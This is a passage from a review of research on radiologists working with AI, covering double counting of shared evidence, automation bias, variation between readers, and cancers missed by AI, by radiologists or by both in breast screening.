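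They do not always cancel out. Suppose instead that the radiologist and the AI both put the probability at 30%. Because the finding is present only about 15% of the time, a score of 30% looks like evidence for it. Dividing the odds for 30% (0.43) by the odds for 15% (0.18) gives a raw likelihood ratio of 2.43. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's new odds are 2.43^0.26 × 0.43^0.88, or about 0.60, and her probability rises to about 37%. Roughly two of those seven points come from d being below 1, which pulls every estimate towards 50%, and the rest come from the AI's score.

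The correct answer could be much lower. Suppose that, among all patients, the AI gives a score of about 30% to 17 in every 100 with the finding and 7 in every 100 without it, a ratio of 2.43. Patients whom the radiologist puts at 30% are different, because she has usually seen something suspicious on the image. If the finding is there, the AI has probably detected the same signs and given a score well above 30%. Among these patients, a score of about 30% might go to 12 in every 100 with the finding and 20 in every 100 without it. The correct ratio would then be 0.6, and her probability should fall to about 20%.

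She has moved in the wrong direction. Given what she had seen, she should have expected a higher score from the AI, but she took its score as support because it was higher than a typical patient's. These figures are hypothetical, but the researchers estimate that the raw and correct ratios pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of readings.

### Why underweighting alone cannot make AI harmful

A change in probability matters to a patient only if it changes the decision. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a typical reader treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. For such a reader, follow-up is worthwhile when the probability of a finding is above one in three.

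A radiologist whose only error is underweighting the AI uses the correct ratio and gives her own opinion full weight (d = 1), but gives the AI's evidence too little (b below 1). Her probability moves in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose she starts at 30% and the AI adds new evidence with a ratio of 4. She should move to 63%, but with a weight of 0.26 she moves only to 38%. Both figures are above one in three, so she correctly decides on follow-up.

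The same holds for any starting point and any threshold. Her new probability always lies between her old one and the correct one, so if it crosses the threshold, the correct probability must be on that side too. If it doesn't cross, she makes the same decision as she would without AI. She loses some of the benefit, but the AI never moves her away from the decision that the evidence supports. That decision can still be wrong for a particular patient.

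Double counting removes this protection. In the second example, the radiologist starts at 30% and would not recommend follow-up. The evidence supports that decision, since the correct probability is 20%. But after seeing the AI's score, she raises her estimate to 37% and recommends follow-up, which is a false alarm. Giving the AI less weight would make the increase smaller but would not turn it into a decrease.

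The proof that underweighting is harmless requires d to be exactly 1. The estimate is slightly lower, at 0.88, and the resulting pull towards 50% could cause a few wrong decisions by itself. Overweighting can also do harm without double counting, because a reader who overshoots the correct probability may cross the threshold when the correct probability does not.

Underweighting can even protect a reader who double counts. If the radiologist in the second example had given the AI full weight, she would have gone up to 54% instead of 37%. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this protection matters. Their model has two main quantities: the weight that a person gives the AI, and the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For someone who ignores the overlap entirely, seeing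 the AI's output can lower average accuracy only if

overlap > 1 − weight ÷ 2

If the reader gives the AI's evidence full weight, the danger begins when the reader already knows half of that evidence. At a weight of 0.26, it begins when the reader already knows 87%. Training that persuades radiologists to trust an AI more could therefore backfire unless it also teaches them to allow for the evidence they share with the AI.

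### How strong the evidence for double counting is

Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of their model. Radiologists used the raw ratio in the first and the correct ratio in the second. In the third, they also allowed for what they and the AI thought about the patient's other findings. The first version fitted far better. Its J-statistic, which measures how badly a model fits, was 3, compared with 32 for the second and 29 for the third, and formal tests rejected both in favour of the first.

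Much of the difference comes from how the radiologists responded to AI scores between 20% and 60%. On average they raised their probabilities, as in the second example, while readers who used the correct ratio would have lowered them. Underweighting would make that reduction smaller but could not turn it into an increase.

The researchers also grouped the readings by how the raw ratio compared with the correct one. The table shows how AI assistance changed the average error in each group, and how it would have changed under three kinds of behaviour. Negative numbers mean that the error fell.

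| Raw ratio compared with correct ratio | Share of readings | Observed | Correct use of AI | Underweighting only | Underweighting and double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Same direction, stronger | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

Only the model with double counting correctly predicts that AI will increase error in the last two groups. It gets the directions of the changes right but greatly understates their size. Chance variation between readings may be part of the reason, since a radiologist who is far off on one reading will often be closer on the next, with or without AI.

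Weighting each group by its share of readings gives a rough estimate of how much the mistakes reduced the benefit of AI. Correct use of the AI would have reduced the average error by about 0.077, a third of the error without AI. Underweighting alone would have left about 70% of that gain, but the radiologists actually gained approximately nothing. On these estimates, most of the loss came from double counting. The comparison is imprecise because the underweighting-only version has its own estimate of b, 0.53. The ideal reader's probabilities are also perfectly calibrated, meaning that findings she rates at 30% are present 30% of the time, so part of her advantage does not come from the AI.

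A more serious concern about the result is that the radiologists' probabilities were too high on average, at 23%, when the panel found the two conditions in only about 15% of readings. A radiologist whose initial estimate of 30% is too high should lower it even if the AI provides no new information. Some of the changes that appear to go in the wrong direction could therefore be due to high initial estimates rather than double counting.

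To check this, the researchers replaced each radiologist's unaided probability with the actual frequency of the finding in cases given that probability. The version with double counting still fitted much better than the other two, although none fitted well. But the weights changed to b = 0.60 and d = 0.64, so the radiologists appeared to give the AI's evidence almost the same weight as their own. The evidence for double counting is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favoured their own opinion over the AI's.

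A simpler explanation would be that radiologists fear being blamed for a missed disease, so they let the AI raise their probabilities but never lower them. This would explain why scores in the middle of the range did harm, but not why very low scores helped, since those led the radiologists to lower their probabilities.

### Evidence from other tasks

Experiments outside medicine support the finding that people underweight AI, but provide less evidence of double counting. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8b. The participants gave the AI a weight of 0.285, close to the radiologists' 0.26. Their accuracy still rose by 21 percentage points, so people can underweight AI heavily and still benefit a lot when it provides much information they lack. The overlap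 in these data was too small to show reliably whether people allowed for it.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if the participants gave the AI its proper weight. Those using GPT-4o would gain another 2.6 points, while those using Llama would gain almost nothing.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, also found underweighting, but their results cast doubt on the model's log-odds form. They asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their answer. Participants changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a confident opinion and hardly at all when it agreed with one, whereas the log-odds model predicts the largest changes when a participant's first estimate is near 50% and the smallest when it is almost certain. The log-odds model captured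 only 42% of the predictable variation in their answers, while two alternative rules each captured more than 90%.

This may not carry over to the radiologists, who saw a probability for each finding rather than only a verdict. Kovach and colleagues note that, in the 2023 version of the radiology paper, the log-odds model with double counting did better than 11 alternatives. The weights b and d are still best read as a summary of how the radiologists' answers changed. They do not show that radiologists do anything like this calculation in their heads.

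### Limits of the experiment

The claim that the AI was better than most radiologists depends on using the expert panel as the reference standard. When the researchers used the consensus of the participating radiologists instead, the AI ranked between the 43rd and 48th percentiles, or about average. The lack of benefit from assistance is more robust. Under six alternative ways of scoring the answers, the effect of the AI on average error ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019. Even an average second opinion should improve the accuracy of a reader who uses it correctly, so the radiologists' failure to benefit still needs explaining.

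The AI dates from 2019 and analyses images shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels. Assisted readers might improve on average with a more accurate AI, but they would not necessarily catch up with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if people go on double counting the evidence they share with the AI while it improves, AI alone eventually becomes more accurate than people who use it. Greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce this overlap. In the paper's model, an AI that improves by extracting more from the same pool of evidence still shares about the same proportion of it with the human reader.

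Newer systems show radiologists more than a list of probabilities. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that explains its conclusions in writing. Expert radiologists who used it completed reports on abnormal cases in about 2.5 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes without it, and mostly agreed that it had improved their decisions. An explanation might help a radiologist see that the AI is relying on the same patch she has already noticed, and so avoid counting it twice, but faster reports and favourable opinions are not evidence that it does.

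None of the patients had an earlier chest radiograph, so the radiologists could not make the comparisons they rely on in ordinary practice. Earlier images would have given them information that CheXpert could not use, reducing the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. The improvement from clinical history suggests that earlier images would also have made the radiologists more accurate.

The radiologists also had little time to get used to the AI. In ordinary practice, radiologists' responses to an AI can change a great deal over months of use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. The researchers could not tell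 whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had simply begun to defer to it.

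## Why AI assistance helps some radiologists and harms others

In the chest radiograph experiment, AI assistance made almost no difference on average, but some radiologists became more accurate with it and others less. If hospitals could predict who would benefit, they could give the AI only to those radiologists, but experience, specialty and familiarity with AI predict this poorly.

### Who gained and who lost

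Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the experiment's 227 radiologists and all 15 findings that the AI scored. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's, on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.295-point loss in accuracy to a 1.440-point gain. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so gaining or losing more than a point could change a radiologist's rank considerably. On the broadest question, whether the radiograph was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

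Chance alone would make some radiologists appear to gain and others to lose. To allow for this, the researchers moved each radiologist's result towards the group average, moving noisier results further. Even after this adjustment, the half who did best with AI gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36.

Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools each did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI assistance. The researchers also combined the three to make a prediction and tested it on radiologists whose results they had not used to build it. The radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and the rest gained 0.09. But in the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, less experienced readers gained more than experts, so experience may matter for some tasks and products but not others.

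### How chance can make weak readers seem to benefit most

Weaker readers have more room to improve, but a statistical illusion called regression to the mean explains most of the extra benefit they seem to get from AI assistance in a simple analysis of the chest data.

Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, with a true average error of 10 points, and AI makes no difference to either. One is unlucky with her unaided cases and has an error of 12, while the other is lucky and has an error of 8. With AI, both have an error of 10. AI then seems to have helped a weak reader by 2 points and harmed a strong reader by the same amount.

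The illusion arises because the same unaided readings determine both the measure of skill and the measure of benefit. If the true benefit has nothing to do with skill, a graph of benefit against unaided error will still slope upwards, by

slope = variance due to luck ÷ (variance due to skill + variance due to luck)

When Yu and colleagues deliberately made this mistake, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.31 points of benefit, or 0.36 after correcting for noise in the measure of skill. The formula implies that luck alone would produce a slope of 0.31 if it accounted for 31% of the variation in measured error.

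Split sampling removes the illusion by measuring a radiologist's unaided skill and her benefit from AI on different patients. The researchers set aside one patient to measure the benefit, measured the radiologist's skill on her other unaided cases, and repeated this for every patient. Bad luck with one patient could no longer make a radiologist look both unskilled and helped by AI. With this method, the link between unaided error and benefit was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

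### Readers who judge their own accuracy well

Martin used all 227 radiologists and a similar form of split sampling, but added a second trait, how well a radiologist's confidence matched her accuracy. Giving a finding a 20% probability counts as answering "no" with 80% confidence. If a radiologist's average confidence is 90% and 90% of her answers are right, she is perfectly calibrated on this measure. Her calibration is worse the further her average confidence is above or below her accuracy.

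Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more accuracy from AI, a difference nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more. A plausible explanation is that radiologists who know how often they are wrong are more willing to accept help when they need it.

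Calibration alone did not predict how much a radiologist benefited from AI assistance. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated benefited more. But well-calibrated radiologists also tended to be accurate (Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7), and accuracy reduced the benefit. A hospital that chose readers by calibration alone would therefore choose many who were already accurate and had little to gain.

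The finding is also fragile. It was not statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists or with two other measures of calibration, although the estimates were in the same direction. Among the 33 radiologists who read every patient under all conditions, the estimate was only 0.15 points and could easily be due to chance. The measure behind the finding compares averages, so a radiologist can score perfectly on it without knowing which of her answers are wrong.

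### What happens when the AI is wrong

The AI's errors predicted harm far better than any trait of the radiologists. Yu and colleagues found that assistance reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, which was about four-fifths of the time. Larger AI errors increased radiologists' error, by 1.5 points when the AI was off by 20 to 40 points and by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80, which was very rare. The many small gains and a few larger losses nearly cancelled out. The pattern did not hold for every finding, and it was unclear when the researchers measured performance by AUC instead.

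Most of the harm came from the AI's overestimates. When the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, radiologists' error rose by 2.9 points, but when it was too low by the same amount, their error fell by 2.7 points. This is probably because the radiologists' own probabilities tended to be too high, so the AI's underestimates moved them closer to the panel's.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong advice affects radiologists. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

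| Experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates how much wrong suggestions lowered the second figure, because correct suggestions presumably raised the first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the results do not carry over directly to hospitals.

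In Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), *Automation bias in action*, ten experienced NHS readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a real AI product. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set, and the readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also paused on slightly fewer places per second, which suggests that they searched less carefully when the AI marked nothing suspicious.

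However, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI on the 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked. A low score may have reassured them even when it came with a mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three AI marks with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. Practice may also have helped, since the AI-assisted reading always came second.

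AI can also draw radiologists' attention to cancers. In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, their AUC was 4% higher and they looked longer at the areas that contained lesions.

Experience seems to protect readers from false alarms more than from missed cancers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly flagged scans as normal without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each group had only 30 such readings.

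### Five years of use in one health system

Reader studies last hours or weeks, so they cannot show whether radiologists adapt to AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied records of 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots from eight sites that introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. When the AI flagged a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist a heat map of the suspicious area. On average, radiologists rejected fewer flags after the first year, but individual radiologists behaved very differently.

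By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the flags, while one in 20 rejected about half or more. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because each radiologist saw few flags. The published totals imply about 5,700 flagged scans among 187 radiologists, or roughly 31 each over the whole period. A radiologist who saw two flags in a year and rejected one would have a rejection rate of 50%. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%. Experience made no clear difference, as in the chest experiment.

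How often radiologists inspected the AI's evidence may matter more. Those who moved the cursor over the AI's key image for about a quarter of flags agreed with the AI 91% of the time. Agreement was about 81% both for those who did so for 8% of flags and for those who did so for 45%. The researchers suggest that these two groups rejected flags for different reasons, the 8% group because it ignored the alerts and the 45% group because it checked them critically.

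The study had no independent reference standard, so it cannot show which radiologists were right to reject flags. The reported percentages imply that only 26 patients had a second scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, and that the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of those scans showed no clot and 8 showed a clot. Even these results are hard to interpret, because a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

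### How readers can trust an AI both too little and too much

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI too little weight, whereas the mammography experiments seem to show that radiologists gave it too much. The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different cases. Experiments on automation bias concentrate on cases where the AI is wrong, and a radiologist who gives the AI any weight will sometimes repeat its mistakes.

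The radiologist in the earlier example, whose only mistake is underweighting the AI, raises her estimate from 30% to 38% when she should raise it to 63%. She recommends follow-up. If the patient is healthy, the AI seems to have misled her, but a radiologist who used the evidence perfectly would also have recommended follow-up.

For another patient, she first estimates a 10% probability of disease. The AI's result should move her to 69%, but she moves only to 19% and misses the disease. She gives the AI too little weight in both cases, although the first looks like over-reliance.

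Dratsch and colleagues found both kinds of error. Inexperienced readers usually followed wrong suggestions, but they also chose the wrong category on a fifth of the mammograms where the AI was correct. If the rates in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time overall and very experienced readers about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given the correct category 70% of the time.

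Trust also differs between readers and settings. Kovach and colleagues found that people who believed an AI was more accurate gave it more weight, and the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment would have encouraged that belief. Readers can be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists who read second were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI. They had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision, but they dismissed a few cancers that the AI had flagged.

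Radiologists may miss cancers because they search less when using AI, which is a separate problem from how they weight its output. The model in the chest experiment assumes that a radiologist's own evidence stays the same when she sees the AI's output. If she searches a mammogram less because the AI left it unmarked, she collects less evidence of her own, and weighting that evidence correctly cannot make up for the findings she missed.

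### Whether selection, training or better displays could help

Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to an AI before deciding whether to provide it. Such a test would need many patients. In Martin's data, the change in accuracy with AI had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points across readings. With 60 patients, the standard error of a radiologist's average gain would be about 1.2 points, more than twice the average gain in the experiment. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take roughly 1,400 patients. A short test could identify a radiologist whom the AI harms badly, but it could not reliably show whether the AI helps or harms the rest.

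Training might help if it improves radiologists' sense of when they are wrong. Ruffle and colleagues found that two of 11 radiologists were well calibrated when they read brain scans unaided, compared with eight when they could see the AI's prediction. Calibration can evidently change, although the study did not test whether the improvement lasted without the AI.

The best evidence on training comes from two field experiments in *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer on CT scans. Those who had AI during training were later more accurate both with and without it, and the benefit was larger with it. But their errors were more alike than those of novices who had AI only while making diagnoses. That could weaken a check by a second reader, who would tend to make the same mistakes. In the second experiment, novices who used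 AI on earlier cases did better on later ones without it, and their errors became less alike.

Radiologists could learn from feedback on real cases when the AI had been right, but this feedback is slow and often never comes. If both the radiologist and the AI miss a woman's cancer, she may not be diagnosed for years. Even an accurate sense of the AI's reliability can become outdated. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser, who recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on local cases, because an update to the software or the mammography machine can change the AI's performance.

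In RSNA's account of his study, Dratsch's suggestions include showing users the AI's probabilities and teaching them how it produces its results. The radiologists in the chest experiment saw the AI's probabilities and received an introduction to it, but did not benefit on average.

Heat maps that show which parts of the image influenced the AI have had more success. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. Radiologists followed 36% of the altered suggestions without heat maps and 18% with them. But they always saw the heat maps in the last round, when they had had the most practice. If the maps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they may also have exposed the altered suggestions in a way they would not expose a genuine mistake.

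The Milan researchers also propose that radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's. Their results suggest that this alone may not help much. When radiologists saw the AI's suggestion after an unaided reading, they still changed their answer towards the wrong suggestion in 34% of the altered cases.

Another approach is to tell radiologists when to rely on the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that sorts mammograms into those where a positive AI result is reliable, those where a negative one is reliable, and uncertain cases that radiologists should judge for themselves. Sensitivity was 95% with this guidance, 73% with ordinary AI output and 62% without AI. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly, so some of the gain may have come from radiologists being more willing to recall women rather than better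 able to tell cancer from healthy tissue. The researchers presented the results at a conference in late 2026 and say larger studies are needed.

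## Cancers missed by the AI, by the radiologist and by both

An AI can raise a radiologist's sensitivity only by catching cancers she misses, so its value as a second reader depends on how many of those cancers it also misses.

### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20% of cancers. If their errors are independent, the AI misses 20% of the cancers that the radiologist misses, so both miss 4% of all cancers. If the AI instead misses 60% of the radiologist's misses, both miss 12%. In general,

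share missed by both = share the radiologist misses × share of those that the AI also misses

The highest possible joint sensitivity is 100% minus the share of cancers that both miss. It is 96% if the errors are independent and 88% with the heavier overlap. Since the radiologist finds 80% alone, the overlap halves the most that the AI could add, from 16 percentage points to 8. Reaching the maximum requires acting on every correct flag from either reader. A programme could do this by recalling every woman flagged by either, but it would then also recall all the women flagged in error.

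The AI and the radiologist will almost inevitably miss some of the same cancers, because a faint cancer is hard for any reader. Suppose 80% of cancers are easy and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each reader misses 80% of those. Each reader then misses 20% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss about 13% of all cancers (0.05² × 80% + 0.8² × 20%), more than three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent across all cancers.

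### How much the misses overlap in practice

To measure overlap, researchers must follow women after the screen to find the cancers that neither reader found. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* used a national cancer registry to identify 143 cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a mammogram. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers that South Korean women developed in the other breast after treatment for a first cancer. These women were under surveillance, often with ultrasound as well as mammography.

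| | Screening | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 143 | 454 |
| Found by both | 79 | 205 |
| Found only by the AI | 17 | 66 |
| Found only by radiologists | 21 | 38 |
| Found by neither | 26 | 145 |
| Expected by neither if errors were independent | 14 | 85 |
| Share of radiologists' misses that the AI also missed | 60% | 69% |
| Best possible joint sensitivity | 82% | 68% |

In both groups, the AI and the radiologists missed far more of the same cancers than they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared misses were probably invisible on the mammogram. Among the survivors, doctors used other methods, such as ultrasound, MRI or a physical examination, to find the cancers that radiologists had missed. Even a better radiologist or AI could not have found all of these cancers from the mammograms.

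Studies that count only cancers found at screening cannot show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed. In Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 German women, and an AI scored them independently. Together they found 115 cancers, of which the AI alone flagged 10 and the radiologists alone flagged 13. Any cancers that both missed were still undiagnosed, so the study could not count them.

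Such a count also favours radiologists, for the same reason that the choice of cancers did in the Singapore study. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared first readers in southern Denmark with an AI set to the same specificity. The AI flagged 1,156 of the cancers found at screening and the first readers flagged 1,252, but the AI also flagged 117 interval cancers, compared with the readers' 39. In total, the AI flagged 1,273 cancers and the readers 1,291.

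### Which cancers each one misses

In the German study, the AI flagged 10 cancers that the radiologists did not. Nine were invasive, and all nine were luminal-A-like, a type that tends to grow slowly and respond to hormone treatment. Four were purely lobular cancers, which often spread through the breast in thin strands without forming a distinct lump. The AI found 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study, while the average radiologist found seven.

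Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs target. Partly for this reason, Lehnen and colleagues conclude that programmes should keep human readers. But the AI found eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers and the average reader found about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a much larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI for 115,973 women. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two human readers had flagged. The researchers rated 93% of the 231 as higher risk. This does not necessarily contradict the finding above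 that AI mostly adds slow-growing cancers, because they counted every invasive cancer as higher risk, including the slow-growing kinds. In the registry study, too, invasive cancers made up a larger share of the AI's detections (76%) than of the radiologists' (69%).

Findings on the size of missed cancers conflict. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only the AI or only the readers had caught. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the readers missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the averages were 10 mm and 16 mm. In a study in Germany, however, the AI found 36 of the 39 smallest invasive cancers, while the average reader found 28. The studies used different samples, and each had too few missed cancers to establish which sizes an AI tends to miss.

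Dense breasts contain a lot of glandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. AI may help most with these mammograms. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, its sensitivity was 81% for women with the densest breasts, compared with 63% for double reading. The researchers counted a cancer as detected by the AI if the examination received the AI's top score, as did the examinations of 9% of all women with a negative screening result.

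### Interval cancers: a high score and a mark in the right place

Researchers test whether an AI could have caught interval cancers earlier by running it on the mammograms that radiologists had cleared. A high score alone is weak evidence that it could have. An AI that gives its top score to 10% of healthy women would also give it to about 10% of interval cancers by chance. And if the AI marks a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast, a radiologist who checks it will rightly dismiss it.

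Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, checked the AI's scores and marks for 46 Norwegian interval cancers. The AI gave 27 of them an intermediate or high score (8 to 10), but its highest-scoring mark was in the right place for only 16. Three radiologists who knew where each cancer had later appeared saw obvious or subtle signs of it in 10 of those 16. If a programme had acted only on scores of 10, the AI would have correctly marked 11 of the 46.

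British results show a similar drop when the AI has to mark the cancer in the right place. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 25% of 336 interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of the flagged cases, but the exact lesion in only 58%. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied two of the same screening services in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They found that the AI's sensitivity for interval cancers was 27% when any flag counted and 16% when the mark had to be in the right place.

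The drop was steeper in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of American women who had undergone breast surgery or had clips left from a biopsy. Ten of their 18 interval cancers had an intermediate or elevated score, but the AI had marked only three of the cancers. Scars and clips may have led it to mark other places. In a more encouraging American study, of tomosynthesis, the AI could reduce interval cancers by up to a third, according to RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*.

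The largest review of individual images is an older Swedish one by Lång and colleagues (2021), which *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarizes. The AI gave its top score to 143 of 429 interval cancers, and 83 of those 143 were both visible in hindsight and correctly marked. Detecting these 83 at screening could have reduced interval cancers by 19%. The potential reduction fell to 11% if the AI flagged only 4% of women, and to 5% if it flagged only 1%.

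| Interval cancers | Number | Scored high | Marked in the right place | Right place and visible in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, tomosynthesis | 46 | 59% | 35% | 22% |
| England, two services | 136 | 27% | 16% | Not reported |
| United States, earlier surgery or clips | 18 | 56% | 17% | Not reported |
| Sweden | 429 | 33% | Not reported | 19% |

The biggest studies report only the AI's score. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the tenth of Norwegian examinations with the highest scores included 38% of interval cancers, nearly four times the share expected by chance, but the researchers did not check where the AI's marks were. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers* describes a British study of a model that predicts a woman's future risk. The fifth of women with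 the highest scores had over 40% of the interval cancers. A risk score could help decide who should have an extra MRI or ultrasound, but a radiologist cannot use it to locate a cancer.

Even a correct AI mark may be of little use if the radiologist sees nothing there. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined earlier screens of Norwegian women whose cancers were found at screening. It included women whom either of two AIs had placed in the top 10% both two and four years before diagnosis. Four years before diagnosis, the AIs had marked the site of the later cancer in about 60% of these cases. Two radiologists who knew the site judged that 89% of the correctly marked screens showed nothing there or changes too vague to make a recall likely.

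Part of the AI's advantage lies in patterns that radiologists cannot confirm by eye, which is a reason to doubt that radiologists and AI simply notice different things. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists could see signs of cancer in hindsight on only 37 of 119 earlier screens. If the final decision rests on what a radiologist can see, the other 82 screens would probably not lead to a recall, whatever the AI marked.

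### Cancers lost at arbitration

Warren and colleagues measured the effect of requiring people to confirm the AI's flags. Using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, they compared the original pair of human readers with a pairing of the first reader and the AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one reader had flagged before arbitration and the share that the arbiters recalled.

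| Cancers | Reader and AI, before | Reader and AI, after | Two readers, before | Two readers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

Adding the AI doubled the share of interval cancers flagged before arbitration, but arbitration removed almost all of that gain. The arbiters cleared about 32 of the 44 interval cancers flagged in the AI pairing, but also about 13 of the 21 that human readers had flagged, so prejudice against the AI cannot be the whole explanation. These cancers are hard to confirm on a mammogram, whoever flags them.

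The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer: 13 whose cancer the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancer appeared at the next screen. The researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of them. In 36, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly, so the arbiters may have been right to dismiss the area they were shown. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. In 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, and in four it had marked one cancer but not another.

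Earlier mammograms may have misled the arbiters, because a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged from one screen to the next. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI. The AI also displayed its marks without scores, so the arbiters could not tell high-confidence marks from doubtful ones.

Accepting every AI flag would have been a poor way to avoid these misses, because the arbiters correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women, about 25 for each woman with cancer whom they wrongly cleared.

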